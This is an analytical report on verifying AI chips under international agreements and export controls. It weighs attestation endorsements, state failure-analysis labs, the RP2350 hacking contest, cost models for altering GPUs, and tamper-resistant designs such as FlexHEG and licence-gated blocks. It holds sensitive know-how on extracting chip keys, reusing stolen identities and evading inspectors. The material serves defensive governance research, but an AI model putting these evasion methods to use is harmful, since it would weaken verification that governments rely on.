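TEE.fail requires access to the machine, so most responses to it concern who has that access. The question was urgent for some blockchain networks because they let strangers contribute computers, and those strangers can make money by cheating. These networks had relied on attestation much as an inspector would. One target was BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, where a dishonest operator could have stolen secrets and traded ahead of other users without detection. According to the Ritual engineer's review, every network that published a response either already controlled which operators could join or began to do so.

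Intel's version of this reply is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel engineers, describes how a verifier would use it. Each Intel machine has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence. The owner, or a company acting for it, signs an endorsement linking that identifier to the owner's name. The verifier checks the evidence as usual, then looks for an endorsement with the same identifier. Intel does not sign these endorsements, and the verifier must decide which signers to trust.

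By September 2026, Intel was shipping the feature with its attestation software, according to Sakurai. AMD similarly gives registered cloud companies their own signing keys, but it does not appear to offer them to other organisations. Sakurai's alternative, TEE Anchor, works with Intel, AMD and Arm technologies and adds only about five milliseconds to a check. It also lets the owner withdraw its endorsement of a machine. Intel's draft has no direct way to cancel a single endorsement and relies on an expiry date, which Intel's software sets five years ahead by default. The endorsement states who controls a machine, but a buyer could resell the machine years before the endorsement expires.

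This is a good solution for a cloud customer. Suppose a hospital rents a server from a large cloud company, and an outsider who has extracted a key from their own Intel machine tries to trick the hospital into sending its data to a computer in a garage. The table shows the result of each check for the outsider, and for the cloud company if it cheated.

| Check | Outsider with its own machine | Operator with an endorsed machine |
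|---|---|---|
| Intel certificate and signature | Passes | Passes |
| Firmware version | Passes | Passes |
| Measurements match reference values | Passes | Passes |
| Machine is on the operator's endorsed list | Fails | Passes |

The endorsement stops the outsider because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the machine it came from, and that machine is not on the list. It does not stop the operator, but the hospital can accept this because the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own servers and would lose customers if anyone found out. Large cloud companies also guard their buildings well. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security at Google's data centres.

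A custody endorsement means customers must again trust the company that runs the chip, at least not to open the server.

### When the custodian is the suspect

Under an international agreement, the operator that signs the endorsement is also the party under inspection. In the endorsement, it would truthfully state that it controls the machine, but that control is what worries the inspector. The state could extract keys from its own endorsed servers and still pass all four checks in the table.

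Bronk and colleagues warn that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's machines, making the organisation responsible for that risk.

For export control, the value of an endorsement depends on who runs the data centre. If an American cloud company runs a licensed data centre abroad, its endorsement could help the US government confirm that a foreign tenant has not substituted another machine, because the tenant is the suspect and the company could lose its licence. If the foreign buyer runs the data centre itself, its signature adds almost nothing. Even the American company's endorsement would be weaker if the host government could order local staff to open the servers and keep quiet about it. The Ritual engineer raises a similar concern about the United States, which in 2023 issued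 more than 11,000 national security letters, demands for records that the recipient has to keep secret. The engineer's suggestion that such a letter could force a processor manufacturer to hand over keys is speculative, as the review acknowledges, but a government determined to hide a treaty violation would have other means of pressure.

A neutral custodian would be better. After TEE.fail, *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for checking secret software without revealing it, recommends that a third party with no reason to attack either side host the machine. Rival states could do this with the computers that compare chip layouts, because they need only a few and could put them in a third country. They would be very unlikely to agree to the same arrangement for their main AI data centres.

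Outsiders could also confirm where the machines are. A project called Proof of Cloud sends witnesses to check that a cloud provider controls particular hardware. It also plans to monitor continuously, but the Ritual engineer found only the witness visits in operation and doubted that checking processors one by one could work on a large scale. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry and paid staff could do more than a volunteer project, and Intel's format would allow the inspectorate to sign the endorsements instead of the owner.

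Its signature would still show only who controlled the machine when the inspectors were there. If the attack takes 15 minutes, the owner could easily carry it out between annual inspections. The inspectors would have to watch the servers continuously or seal them so that nobody could reach the memory without leaving a trace. This would complicate maintenance, because technicians routinely replace faulty memory modules, and each repair would need an inspector present or a new seal afterwards. A state could also extract the keys before the first inspection, so the inspectors would have to supervise a factory reset of each machine before endorsing it.

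## What a state's chip laboratory could do

TEE.fail did not require opening a processor, but a state could open one with methods that the semiconductor industry uses every day. When a new chip crashes or a customer returns a dead one, engineers use these methods to trace the fault to a particular wire or transistor among billions, which is called failure analysis. Large manufacturers have their own laboratories for it, and some universities and commercial firms rent out the same instruments.

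The instruments can image a circuit, which is how the Bochum researchers compared chips with their designs. They can also read stored bits, because a stored 1 differs physically from a stored 0. Some can cut or add a connection inside a chip, so a company can test a repair on a prototype before paying for new masks. These capabilities are also useful to an attacker, and *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists failure-analysis equipment among the means of reading out a chip's logic and memory. Any state with a chip industry needs such laboratories for legitimate reasons, so an agreement could hardly ban them.

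### A contest to break a one-dollar chip

There are few public measurements of what these laboratories can do. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, is an exception. In August 2024 it released the RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple processor that typically controls a single device) that costs about a dollar. It offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret number from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so the company raised it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

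Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company had received four valid entries by the time it announced the contest results in January 2025. All four required possession of the chip. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip outside the contest, found another weakness.

| Who found it | What the attack defeated | What Raspberry Pi did later |
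|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | The circuit that reads security settings at power-on | Fixed it in new chips |
| Marius Muench | A restart function in the boot code | Fixed it in new chips; a setting protects old ones |
| Kévin Courdesses | The signature check on firmware | Fixed it in new chips |
| IOActive | The memory that stores the secret | Promised advice on safer storage |
| Hextree | The lock on that memory | Fixed it in new chips; settings protect old ones |

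The RP2350 has secure boot and detectors that halt it when somebody disturbs its power supply. Cullen, Muench and Courdesses, each working alone, got past these defences by making the chip malfunction briefly at a critical moment. Muench described months of work with many dead ends. Courdesses built a laser system on a limited budget. Raspberry Pi was impressed enough to pay all four entrants the full prize, and it lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how much a laser attack costs.

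These people were working for a $20,000 prize. A state could pay a permanent team many times that and would not publish the results.

### Reading a memory sold as unreadable

IOActive's entry is the closest to what a state laboratory would do. It targeted the type of memory in which many chips keep their secret keys. Each bit is a microscopic spot where an insulating layer is either intact or permanently broken, and the layer is too thin for an ordinary electron microscope to show the difference. Synopsys, which designed the RP2350's memory, advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect" (quoted in Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*).

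Before this team's work, an attacker could examine the bits one at a time, at a cost of more than $500,000 for a 256-bit key, according to the team's academic paper, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). The team showed that a standard failure-analysis technique could read many bits together, after about a day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument.

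The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but the University of Washington rents one to companies for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for a member of staff. At those rates, even two eight-hour days would cost only $5,840. That is less than a hundredth of the $768,000 that 256 separate examinations would cost at the $3,000 each quoted by one commercial laboratory. The better attack needed no new equipment, and the memory had seemed safe because the best attack known until then was slow.

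IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would spend one to two weeks preparing on practice chips, then one to two days on each target. The attack destroys the chip. The published version reads neighbouring bits in pairs and does not show which of the two is set, though this is often enough to recover a key if the rest of the memory is blank. A manufacturer can store keys in a pattern that hides them from this version, but the researchers expect that a more elaborate one could defeat this protection.

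Raspberry Pi released a corrected chip in summer 2025. According to *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company rewrote the permanent boot code and strengthened the circuitry around the memory by changing some wiring layers. It did not change the memory itself. It stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock, but it could not rewrite the boot code in chips that customers already had. By then it had sold more than half a million circuit boards carrying the RP2350.

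The company's second contest offered another $20,000 for an attack on the chip's encryption software, which its engineers had designed to reveal nothing useful through its power consumption. Nobody had won after almost six months, and the company removed one of the defences to make the task easier, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). This suggests that engineers can make a particular attack much harder when they design against it from the start, although the contest is weak evidence about a laboratory that would keep a successful attack secret.

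### What carries over to an H100

The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the RP2350 on a 40 nm process and the H100 on 4N, a far more advanced one. The RP2350 has an area of about 5.5 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and shares its package with stacks of memory.

IOActive expected its technique to work on this type of memory in general, but had tested it only on the RP2350's. Synopsys' *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP* advertises memory of the same general type for processes of 7 nm and below, so modern chips can still use it. Nvidia does not appear to have said which kind of memory holds the H100's device identity key. It may also encrypt the stored key, as Caliptra does, in which case a laboratory that read the memory would still have to find the circuit that decrypts the key. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend encrypting the key because the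 memory is easy to recognise under a microscope, whereas a decryption circuit is hard to find among millions of ordinary logic gates.

Practicing on AI chips would also cost more. A team can ruin a hundred RP2350s for about $100, while a hundred H100s would cost $3 million at the 2023 price of $30,000 each. Most academic researchers couldn't afford that, but it is a small sum for a state.

The contest is therefore good evidence that outsiders can break defences a manufacturer trusted, and that one new technique can make an attack far cheaper, but it is weak evidence about how long an attack on an H100 would take or how often it would succeed.

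### A key, an altered chip or a shared flaw

A state might use its laboratory to learn one GPU's secret key, to alter a GPU so that it reports falsely, or to find a flaw that works on every GPU of the same model. These differ greatly in value to a state that has to deceive a verifier about thousands of GPUs.

| Aim | What one success provides | What the state must repeat for each GPU |
|---|---|---|
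| Learn a key | False reports under one GPU's identity | The whole extraction, which may destroy the GPU |
| Alter a chip | One working GPU with false reports | Delicate physical work that the GPU must survive |
| Find a shared flaw | A method for every unrepaired GPU of that model | Only the final attack, perhaps just software |

IOActive's method of learning a key destroys the GPU. An ordinary computer could keep signing reports as the destroyed GPU, but the state needs working GPUs to do forbidden work. It would have to install an unregistered GPU in place of the destroyed one and have the computer answer attestation requests for it. A state with spare unregistered GPUs could instead run them in a hidden building without any stolen keys. The keys would help mainly if it wanted to use a declared data centre, which already has the power and cooling.

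Broken GPUs are a cheaper source of keys than working ones. A GPU that failed because of a bad memory stack may still contain an intact key, and a state loses little by destroying the GPU to extract it. An agreement should therefore require owners to hand over failed GPUs, and the verifier should immediately stop accepting those GPUs' identities.

Altering a chip would be more useful to the state. If a laboratory could change the circuit that takes or reports measurements, the GPU would sign false reports with its own genuine key, and nothing in them would look wrong. The GPU could also still be used for work. But it would have to survive being opened, altered and reassembled, then run at full power for months. Gu and colleagues expected that opening a modern GPU would, on its own, probably destroy it.

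A state looking for a flaw shared by every GPU of a model could destroy each chip it studies in the laboratory, because what it learns would apply to the others. It could photograph the permanent boot code and look for mistakes in it. Video-game enthusiasts already extract such code from older chips to preserve classic games. The state could also look for secrets that Nvidia stores in every GPU of a model. If one shared key decrypts the firmware, for example, extracting that key from a single GPU would expose the firmware of them all.

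A shared flaw could be far worse for a verifier than stolen keys. Every chip of the original RP2350 version had the same mistakes in its boot code, but exploiting them required attaching equipment to each chip. A data-centre owner using a similar flaw would have to work on each GPU, but would not destroy it. If the flaw needed only software, like the one in AMD's microcode check, the owner could use it on thousands of machines at once. The verifier might never find out, because a state that discovers a flaw has a strong incentive not to report it.

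If the search destroyed 100 H100s and each took $50,000 of laboratory time, it would cost $8 million, including the GPUs but not salaries. The team might find nothing, but a state planning to cheat would probably still try this before it altered GPUs one by one.

### The dispute over cost and scale

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, assessed the security features already in Nvidia's H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes RAND's finding that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". RAND called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary possesses the hardware. The RP2350 results and TEE.fail came after this assessment, and neither gives a reason to be more optimistic.

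Ansari argues that asking whether a chip is "tamper-proof" is the wrong test, because the answer depends on the attacker. The paper sorts adversaries into three tiers:

| Tier | Likely methods | What protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded groups outside government | Selected physical attacks with commercially available tools | The same |
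| States with failure-analysis laboratories | Editing circuits, probing them, reverse engineering a whole chip | Make cheating leave evidence |

Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Ansari regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious danger, because one backdoor added during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study of such threats, finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection.

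Which of these threats matters more depends on the state. China can obtain Nvidia GPUs and study them, but it would need a spy or a hacked supplier to change a design drawn up in America and made in Taiwan. The United States has legal power over the designer, so it would have less need to alter finished chips. In an export-control system, the verifier should probably worry more about laboratory attacks, while a rival state asked to trust American chips should worry more about supply-chain tampering.

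*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a laboratory could alter many AI chips. Petrie argues that on processes below 7 nm, the features are too small for the most common editing tools to resolve. The paper proposes a chip with thousands of separate security circuits. An attacker would have to disable each one without damaging the logic beside it.

The point about size is weaker than it looks. Process names such as "7 nm" no longer measure any particular part of a chip, and the finest wires on these chips are a few tens of nanometres apart. A state would also buy better tools than the most common ones, and toolmakers have a commercial reason to keep improving them because chip companies want to edit their newest prototypes. Petrie's argument about the number of changes needed is stronger, but it applies to a chip that nobody has built yet. The H100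 concentrates its security functions in a few processors, so an attacker might need only a few changes.

An engineer at TamperSec, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jonathan h, estimates that altering a chip would probably cost less than $1,000, including about a day of preparation and less than an hour on a rented instrument. The engineer adds that finer editing tools exist but cost roughly three to five times as much as ordinary ones. TamperSec sells protective enclosures for AI hardware, so it would benefit if customers believed attacks were cheap.

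The day of preparation comes from IOActive's work on the RP2350. Another forum user objected that IOActive had read a chip's memory, not modified its circuit. The engineer agreed but stood by the estimate, since laboratories use the same machine for both. The shared machine supports the hourly price but does not show that an H100 would still work after its circuit was modified. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the GPUs that a laboratory would ruin.

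Ansari and the TamperSec engineer could each be right about the part of the problem they consider. An hour on the instrument is cheap, but altering thousands of GPUs may be impractical if the process destroys most of them.

### An estimate for 10,000 GPUs

Petrie's security goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, which is a reasonable size for an estimate. Suppose a state wants N altered GPUs that still work. Let c be the laboratory cost of each attempt, P the price of a GPU, and y the yield, meaning the fraction of GPUs that come out of the laboratory working and reporting falsely. The state needs N/y attempts. Each costs c and uses a GPU worth P, but at the end the state still owns N working GPUs. The net cost is

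`C = N × ((c + P) / y − P)`

The assumptions are:

| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N | 10,000 | Petrie's security goal |
| P | $30,000 | The 2023 price used by Baker and colleagues |
| c, low | $1,000 | The TamperSec engineer's upper estimate |
| c, middle | $5,840 | Two eight-hour days at the University of Washington's rates |
| c, high | $50,000 | Five days in a specialised facility at $10,000 a day |
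| Time per attempt | 2 working days | IOActive's upper estimate for the RP2350 |
| Capacity | 100 teams, each with its own instrument | Assumed |
| y | 1% to 95% | Unknown |

The high daily rate comes from *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes building an AI model's weights into a chip's circuitry. It estimates that renting a facility to reverse engineer such a chip costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day. The target is different, but the figure is a useful check on the much lower university price.

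| Yield | Cost at $1,000 an attempt | Cost at $5,840 | Cost at $50,000 | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $26 million | $77 million | $542 million | 211 |
| 50% | $320 million | $417 million | $1.3 billion | 400 |
| 10% | $2.8 billion | $3.3 billion | $7.7 billion | 2,000 |
| 1% | $31 billion | $36 billion | $80 billion | 20,000 |

Buying 10,000 GPUs would cost $300 million. At the middle laboratory price, altering that many is cheaper only if at least about 60 percent survive the alteration. If fewer survive, a state that could buy GPUs on the black market at the ordinary price would do better to buy 10,000 unregistered ones and avoid attestation. If export controls raised the black-market price, altering its registered GPUs would be more attractive.

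The cost depends more on the yield, meaning the share of GPUs that survive, than on the laboratory's hourly rate. At the middle laboratory price, a fall in yield from 95 to 10 percent multiplies the cost by more than 40. At a 10 percent yield, raising the laboratory price fifty-fold, from $1,000 to $50,000, less than triples the cost, because most of the money goes on ruined GPUs.

Time is less of an obstacle at high yields. A hundred instruments at, say, $500,000 each would cost $50 million, and at a yield of 50 percent the work would take about a year and a half. The operation would be harder to keep secret, since it would need at least a hundred skilled operators and a supply of GPUs that entered the laboratory and never left.

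Nobody appears to have published a yield for altering an H100-class GPU and returning it to service. The yield would depend partly on how many changes the attack required. If each change succeeds with probability q and the attack needs k of them, the chance that all succeed is `q^k`. With q at 99 percent, a hundred changes all succeed 37 percent of the time, and a thousand almost never do. These figures leave out losses from opening and reassembling the package. Spreading security circuits across a chip is meant to make k large.

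A government could narrow the uncertainty cheaply by giving a good laboratory 20 H100s to alter and return to working order. At the middle price, the GPUs and the laboratory time would cost about $717,000. If all 20 attempts failed, the laboratory's yield would, with 95 percent confidence, be below about 14 percent. At that yield, altering 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $2.3 billion. The trial would need repeating, because a better laboratory might do better and any laboratory would improve with practice, but it would still be more informative than further estimates.

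A state may also need far fewer than 10,000 GPUs. In Gloria Z's example, diverting the equivalent of 100 GPUs is enough to exceed a proposed treaty's strict threshold. Altering 100 GPUs at a yield of 10 percent would cost about $33 million at the middle laboratory price, and 100 teams could finish in 20 working days. Ansari's argument that laboratory attacks do not scale is therefore much less reassuring under a threshold this low than under an agreement that tries to stop very large training runs.

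Altering many GPUs also makes detection easier. If 10,000 of a country's 100,000 GPUs contained altered circuits, inspectors who examined 29 at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. If only 100 did, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Ansari proposes to rely on this kind of evidence, much as nuclear inspectors do. Nobody can guarantee that a state's laboratory will fail, so the standard is that a cheating state should be unable to hide what it has done. Sampling works only if inspectors can recognise an altered GPU, but the damage from opening a package and cutting into a circuit should be easier to find than a backdoor that a foundry built in.

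### What unique keys can reveal

IOActive found that its attack does less harm when each device has its own key, because a shared key puts every device that uses it at risk. With separate keys, a laboratory has to repeat the attack successfully for each identity it wants to use.

A state could try to save work by using each stolen key many times. Suppose it extracts 100 keys and uses each one to answer for 100 GPUs. A verifier that collected reports from all 10,000 GPUs would see every identity 100 times. Even if it checked only 25 GPUs at random, it would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one identity more than once.

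To catch duplicates, the verifier has to keep a list of identities with the place and time of each report. An identity that reports from one city in the morning and another continent in the afternoon is suspicious, even if it never appears twice in one round of checks, because a GPU takes longer than that to ship and install. An identity is also suspicious if it reports again after its owner has declared the GPU broken. If several governments or companies ran separate checks, they would have to compare their lists, or a cheat could use the same identity once with each.

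A duplicate would show that a key had probably left its chip, but not who took it. The owner's laboratory might have extracted it, the factory might have kept a copy, or a thief might have taken it from a GPU sent away for repair. If the verifier revoked the identity immediately, an honest owner could lose the use of a GPU because of somebody else's theft. A fairer first step would be to inspect the GPU that is supposed to hold the key. If the GPU is missing or somebody has opened its package, the owner would need to explain why.

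A careful state would use each stolen key only once and keep the original GPU from reporting again, so the list of identities would look normal. Because each GPU has a unique key, the state would have to repeat the laboratory work for every false GPU. But unique keys give no protection against a flaw that makes genuine GPUs sign false reports, since every identity would still appear exactly once and in the right place.

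## Chip designs meant to resist a state

Two proposals would make future AI chips resist attacks by their owners, which Nvidia did not design the H100 to do. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) adds a second processor to check the AI chip's work and seals both in an enclosure that reacts if somebody opens it. The off-switch design by James Petrie, who has also worked on FlexHEG, spreads thousands of small locks through the AI chip. Each lock stops part of the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Neither design seems to be in any AI chip on sale.

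### A second processor to check the first

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, came up with the idea for FlexHEG. In an early description, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), the chip disables itself when it detects physical tampering. The memo leaves the security of the assembly chain to other proposals. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, then commissioned a fuller design in three parts.

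*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. It could sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the model. The inspector would have to trust the guarantee processor, which could use an open design such as Caliptra. But the inspector could treat the GPU largely as a black box, which would avoid much of the difficulty with Nvidia's closed firmware.

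The processor's location determines which data it can access directly. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think the best place for outside developers to put it is the network card, which links a server's GPUs to the rest of the data centre. There, it can monitor traffic between servers directly. However, it has to request data from a GPU's memory through other components, which an owner might alter to return false data.

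A count of operations across many GPUs can include the same work twice. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the answer back. B's total is 3,000, which includes A's work. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two GPUs performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne's logs therefore record where each piece of work came from, so that the processors can avoid double counting.

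The processor also has to check whether the developer has described a calculation truthfully, which it can do by repeating a random sample of the operations. Petrie and Aarne want it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 main computing units. If it checked one operation in 192 at random, a developer who misdescribed 574 operations would have about a 95 percent chance of being caught.

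Data that leaves the enclosure needs to be encrypted, or the owner could read or change it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5 percent of its computing power, compared with 3 percent for the links between GPUs and 11 percent for the GPU's memory. The higher figure for memory is a good reason to keep it inside the enclosure.

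### The enclosure

For decades, banks have used hardware security modules, which are small computers that store secret keys and erase them if somebody breaks into the enclosure. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, IBM's 4758 went on sale in 1998 with the top rating, Level 4, under the US government standard FIPS 140. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne could find four devices on sale with that rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines.

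Nobody has publicly broken those four. Researchers extracted a key from the older 4758 by exploiting a flaw in its software, without opening the enclosure. The lack of public breaks is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because the makers publish little about their defences and a state that broke one would keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

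A typical enclosure has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. A circuit inside keeps measuring the mesh's electrical properties, which change if a drill cuts it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. The designer must decide what happens when a sensor is triggered.

Erasing the keys protects secrets and prevents false reports, but it could leave the owner with a working GPU that no longer reports to anyone. To prevent this, the enclosure must also destroy the GPU. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do so: a surge from charged capacitors, thousands of tiny fuses spread through the chip, or a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to ruin the circuit. Capacitors are the easiest to add to an existing design, while the fuses have to be part of the chip from the start.

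### Heat, repairs and batteries

A GPU is much harder to seal than a bank's security module because it produces so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. If the sealed enclosure's wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooling equipment goes inside, air or liquid has to cross the wall without leaving a path for tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam with no straight line through it, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that transfers its heat to the wall.

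GPUs also break often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it traced 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. If 5 percent of GPUs failed each year (an assumed rate), an enclosure around eight of them would have a 34 percent chance of containing a failed one after a year, and an enclosure around a 72-GPU rack would have a 98 percent chance. The operator could install spare GPUs inside and leave the failed ones in place, but would have to buy the spares. Small enclosures waste less when a GPU fails, but they have to fit each chip closely and take longer to design.

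The sensors need power even when the server is off, so the enclosure needs a battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power during shipment too, as shippers do for refrigerated goods, and triggering the tamper response if the battery is about to run out. A shipment delayed too long at customs might therefore arrive unusable. False alarms would also be expensive because they would ruin working GPUs. If 100,000 separately sealed GPUs each averaged one false alarm per thousand years, the operator would still lose about 100 a year.

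### Keys that come from the hardware

A physically unclonable function (PUF) could remove the need for both the battery and a factory-installed key. It measures tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can control or copy, and turns them into a secret key. The most common kind uses a block of memory whose cells each tend to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The chip recreates the key whenever it needs it, so a switched-off chip has no stored key for a laboratory to read.

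The measurements vary a little each time, so the chip needs error correction. If each bit came out wrong 5 percent of the time, a 256-bit key would be entirely right only about twice in a million attempts.

A memory-based PUF protects only its own key. O'Gara and colleagues prefer an enclosure-based PUF, which derives the key from physical differences in the mesh. Opening the enclosure changes the mesh and destroys the key, even if the power is off. But the error correction has to tolerate changes in the mesh as the enclosure heats and cools with a 1,200-watt chip, and the more change it tolerates, the more likely it is to miss a very small hole.

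PUFs have other weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne warn that recreating the key can take seconds, while an active sensor responds in milliseconds. The key then passes through ordinary wires and registers, where a laboratory might read it while the chip is running. Losing the key also does not necessarily disable the GPU. The designer could make it do so by encrypting firmware that the GPU needs, but one leaked copy of that firmware might get every disabled GPU of that model working again.

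Using a PUF still requires trusting the manufacturer. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no chip, or record the PUF's raw measurements during testing unless the design prevents that.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a method that identifies a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a key. The method recognised GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but those tests don't show how well it would work among 100,000 GPUs or against a state trying to imitate a GPU.

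### Thousands of locks

Petrie's security blocks do not need an enclosure. Each controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that sends data left or right. One authorisation cycle goes like this:

1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance is zero, so its piece of logic does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce. The chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of states.
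3. The authoriser signs the nonce with its secret key and returns the result, which serves as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the factory built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops until it receives a licence for a new nonce.

The chip stops if the authoriser does not renew its licence, so a smuggled chip in a shielded building can be shut down without sending it a signal. The firmware that carries the nonces and licences cannot defeat the scheme even if it is compromised, because it cannot forge the authoriser's signature.

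Petrie's estimate of the size starts with a compact signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks:

`10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors`

`400 million / 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%`

The arithmetic is right, although the blocks' share of the H100's area would differ slightly from their share of its transistors, because they also need wiring. Petrie's estimate that about 10 kilobytes of data would leave the chip looks low, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. With 100,000 chips and two licences a day for every block, the authoriser would have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

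### Nothing to steal

A laboratory that photographed every transistor in a block would learn only the public key, which is not secret and can check a licence but not create one. The methods that read the RP2350's memory would therefore not help an attacker here. The authoriser holds the secret key, and anyone who stole it could unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests splitting control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches, because nobody can change a key wired into a finished chip.

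An attacker could instead alter the blocks. Attackers usually need only one weak point, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip, and a few mistakes could ruin it. A flaw shared by all the blocks would remove the defender's advantage. For example, if every block's random number generator could be made to repeat an old nonce, an old licence would work again. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on one chip so that no single flaw compromises all of them.

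Some of those alternatives do store secrets. So would an extension that Petrie suggests, in which the blocks sign a record of the chip's work, because signing requires a secret key. The design therefore has its best protection when the blocks are used only to stop a chip, and loses it when they are used to produce attestation reports.

Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once the designer adds detectors for deliberately caused faults and measures to stop the circuit leaking secrets through its power use. Leaks matter less for Petrie's main block, which has no secret to leak. Faults are a fair concern, because an obvious attack is to trick a block into accepting a bad signature. But the chip has room for larger blocks. Blocks ten times as large would take up 5 percent of the H100's transistors, and reducing their number to 1,000 would bring the total back to 0.5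 percent.

The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars and no state backing. Resisting a state is the more ambitious goal. A state might also interfere with the chip's design or manufacture, so someone would have to check the layout for paths that bypass the blocks, then compare finished chips with that layout.

| | FlexHEG | Petrie's blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Report what the chip did, and optionally enforce rules | Stop the chip without a current licence |
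| Secret on the device | A signing key | None in the main design |
| What an attacker must do | Get through one enclosure undetected | Disable most of thousands of blocks |
| Existing chips | Some versions could be added | Not possible |
| Hardest engineering | Cooling, repair and power | Layout and protection against faults |

The designs could be combined, since an enclosure would make it harder to bring tools near the blocks.

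### Prototypes and money

Both ideas are at an early stage. In April 2026, Ansari classed them as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. That is slightly harsh on FlexHEG, since Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, though this is far from a sealed GPU. A team listed in the PL Network directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware and raised seed money from philanthropists. TamperSec, where jonathan h works, says its enclosure prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. According to the summary of a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, tamper-evident enclosures and secure boot have limits against an attacker with unlimited time, which is a particular concern for FlexHEG. None of these groups appears to have published a test in which a good laboratory tried to open an enclosure around a working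 AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside effort to build a working FlexHEG would cost between $10 million and $100 million. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a three-year public programme that would cost about $30 million, the price of 1,000 H100s, and would end with a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

Companies may pay for some of the work on these chips because they want to protect their own models from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect models even if someone physically attacks the hardware. But an owner who buys such a chip wants the enclosure to work and will guard the building around it, whereas under an agreement the enclosure has to withstand attacks by the owner.

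### Seals and inspectors

An enclosure is easier to build if it only has to show that somebody opened it. It probably needs no battery and no way to destroy the GPU. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras for this purpose, and data centres typically have cameras. Petrie and Aarne think two to ten person-years of work could adapt these methods to AI chips.

Imperfect seals can meet Ansari's standard for states, which is that cheating should leave evidence. Suppose a state's technicians leave a visible trace only once in 100 attempts. If they open 1,000 enclosures, the chance that they leave no trace is `0.99^1000`, or about 1 in 23,000. But if inspectors examine only a random tenth of the enclosures, the chance that they find no trace is about 37 percent.

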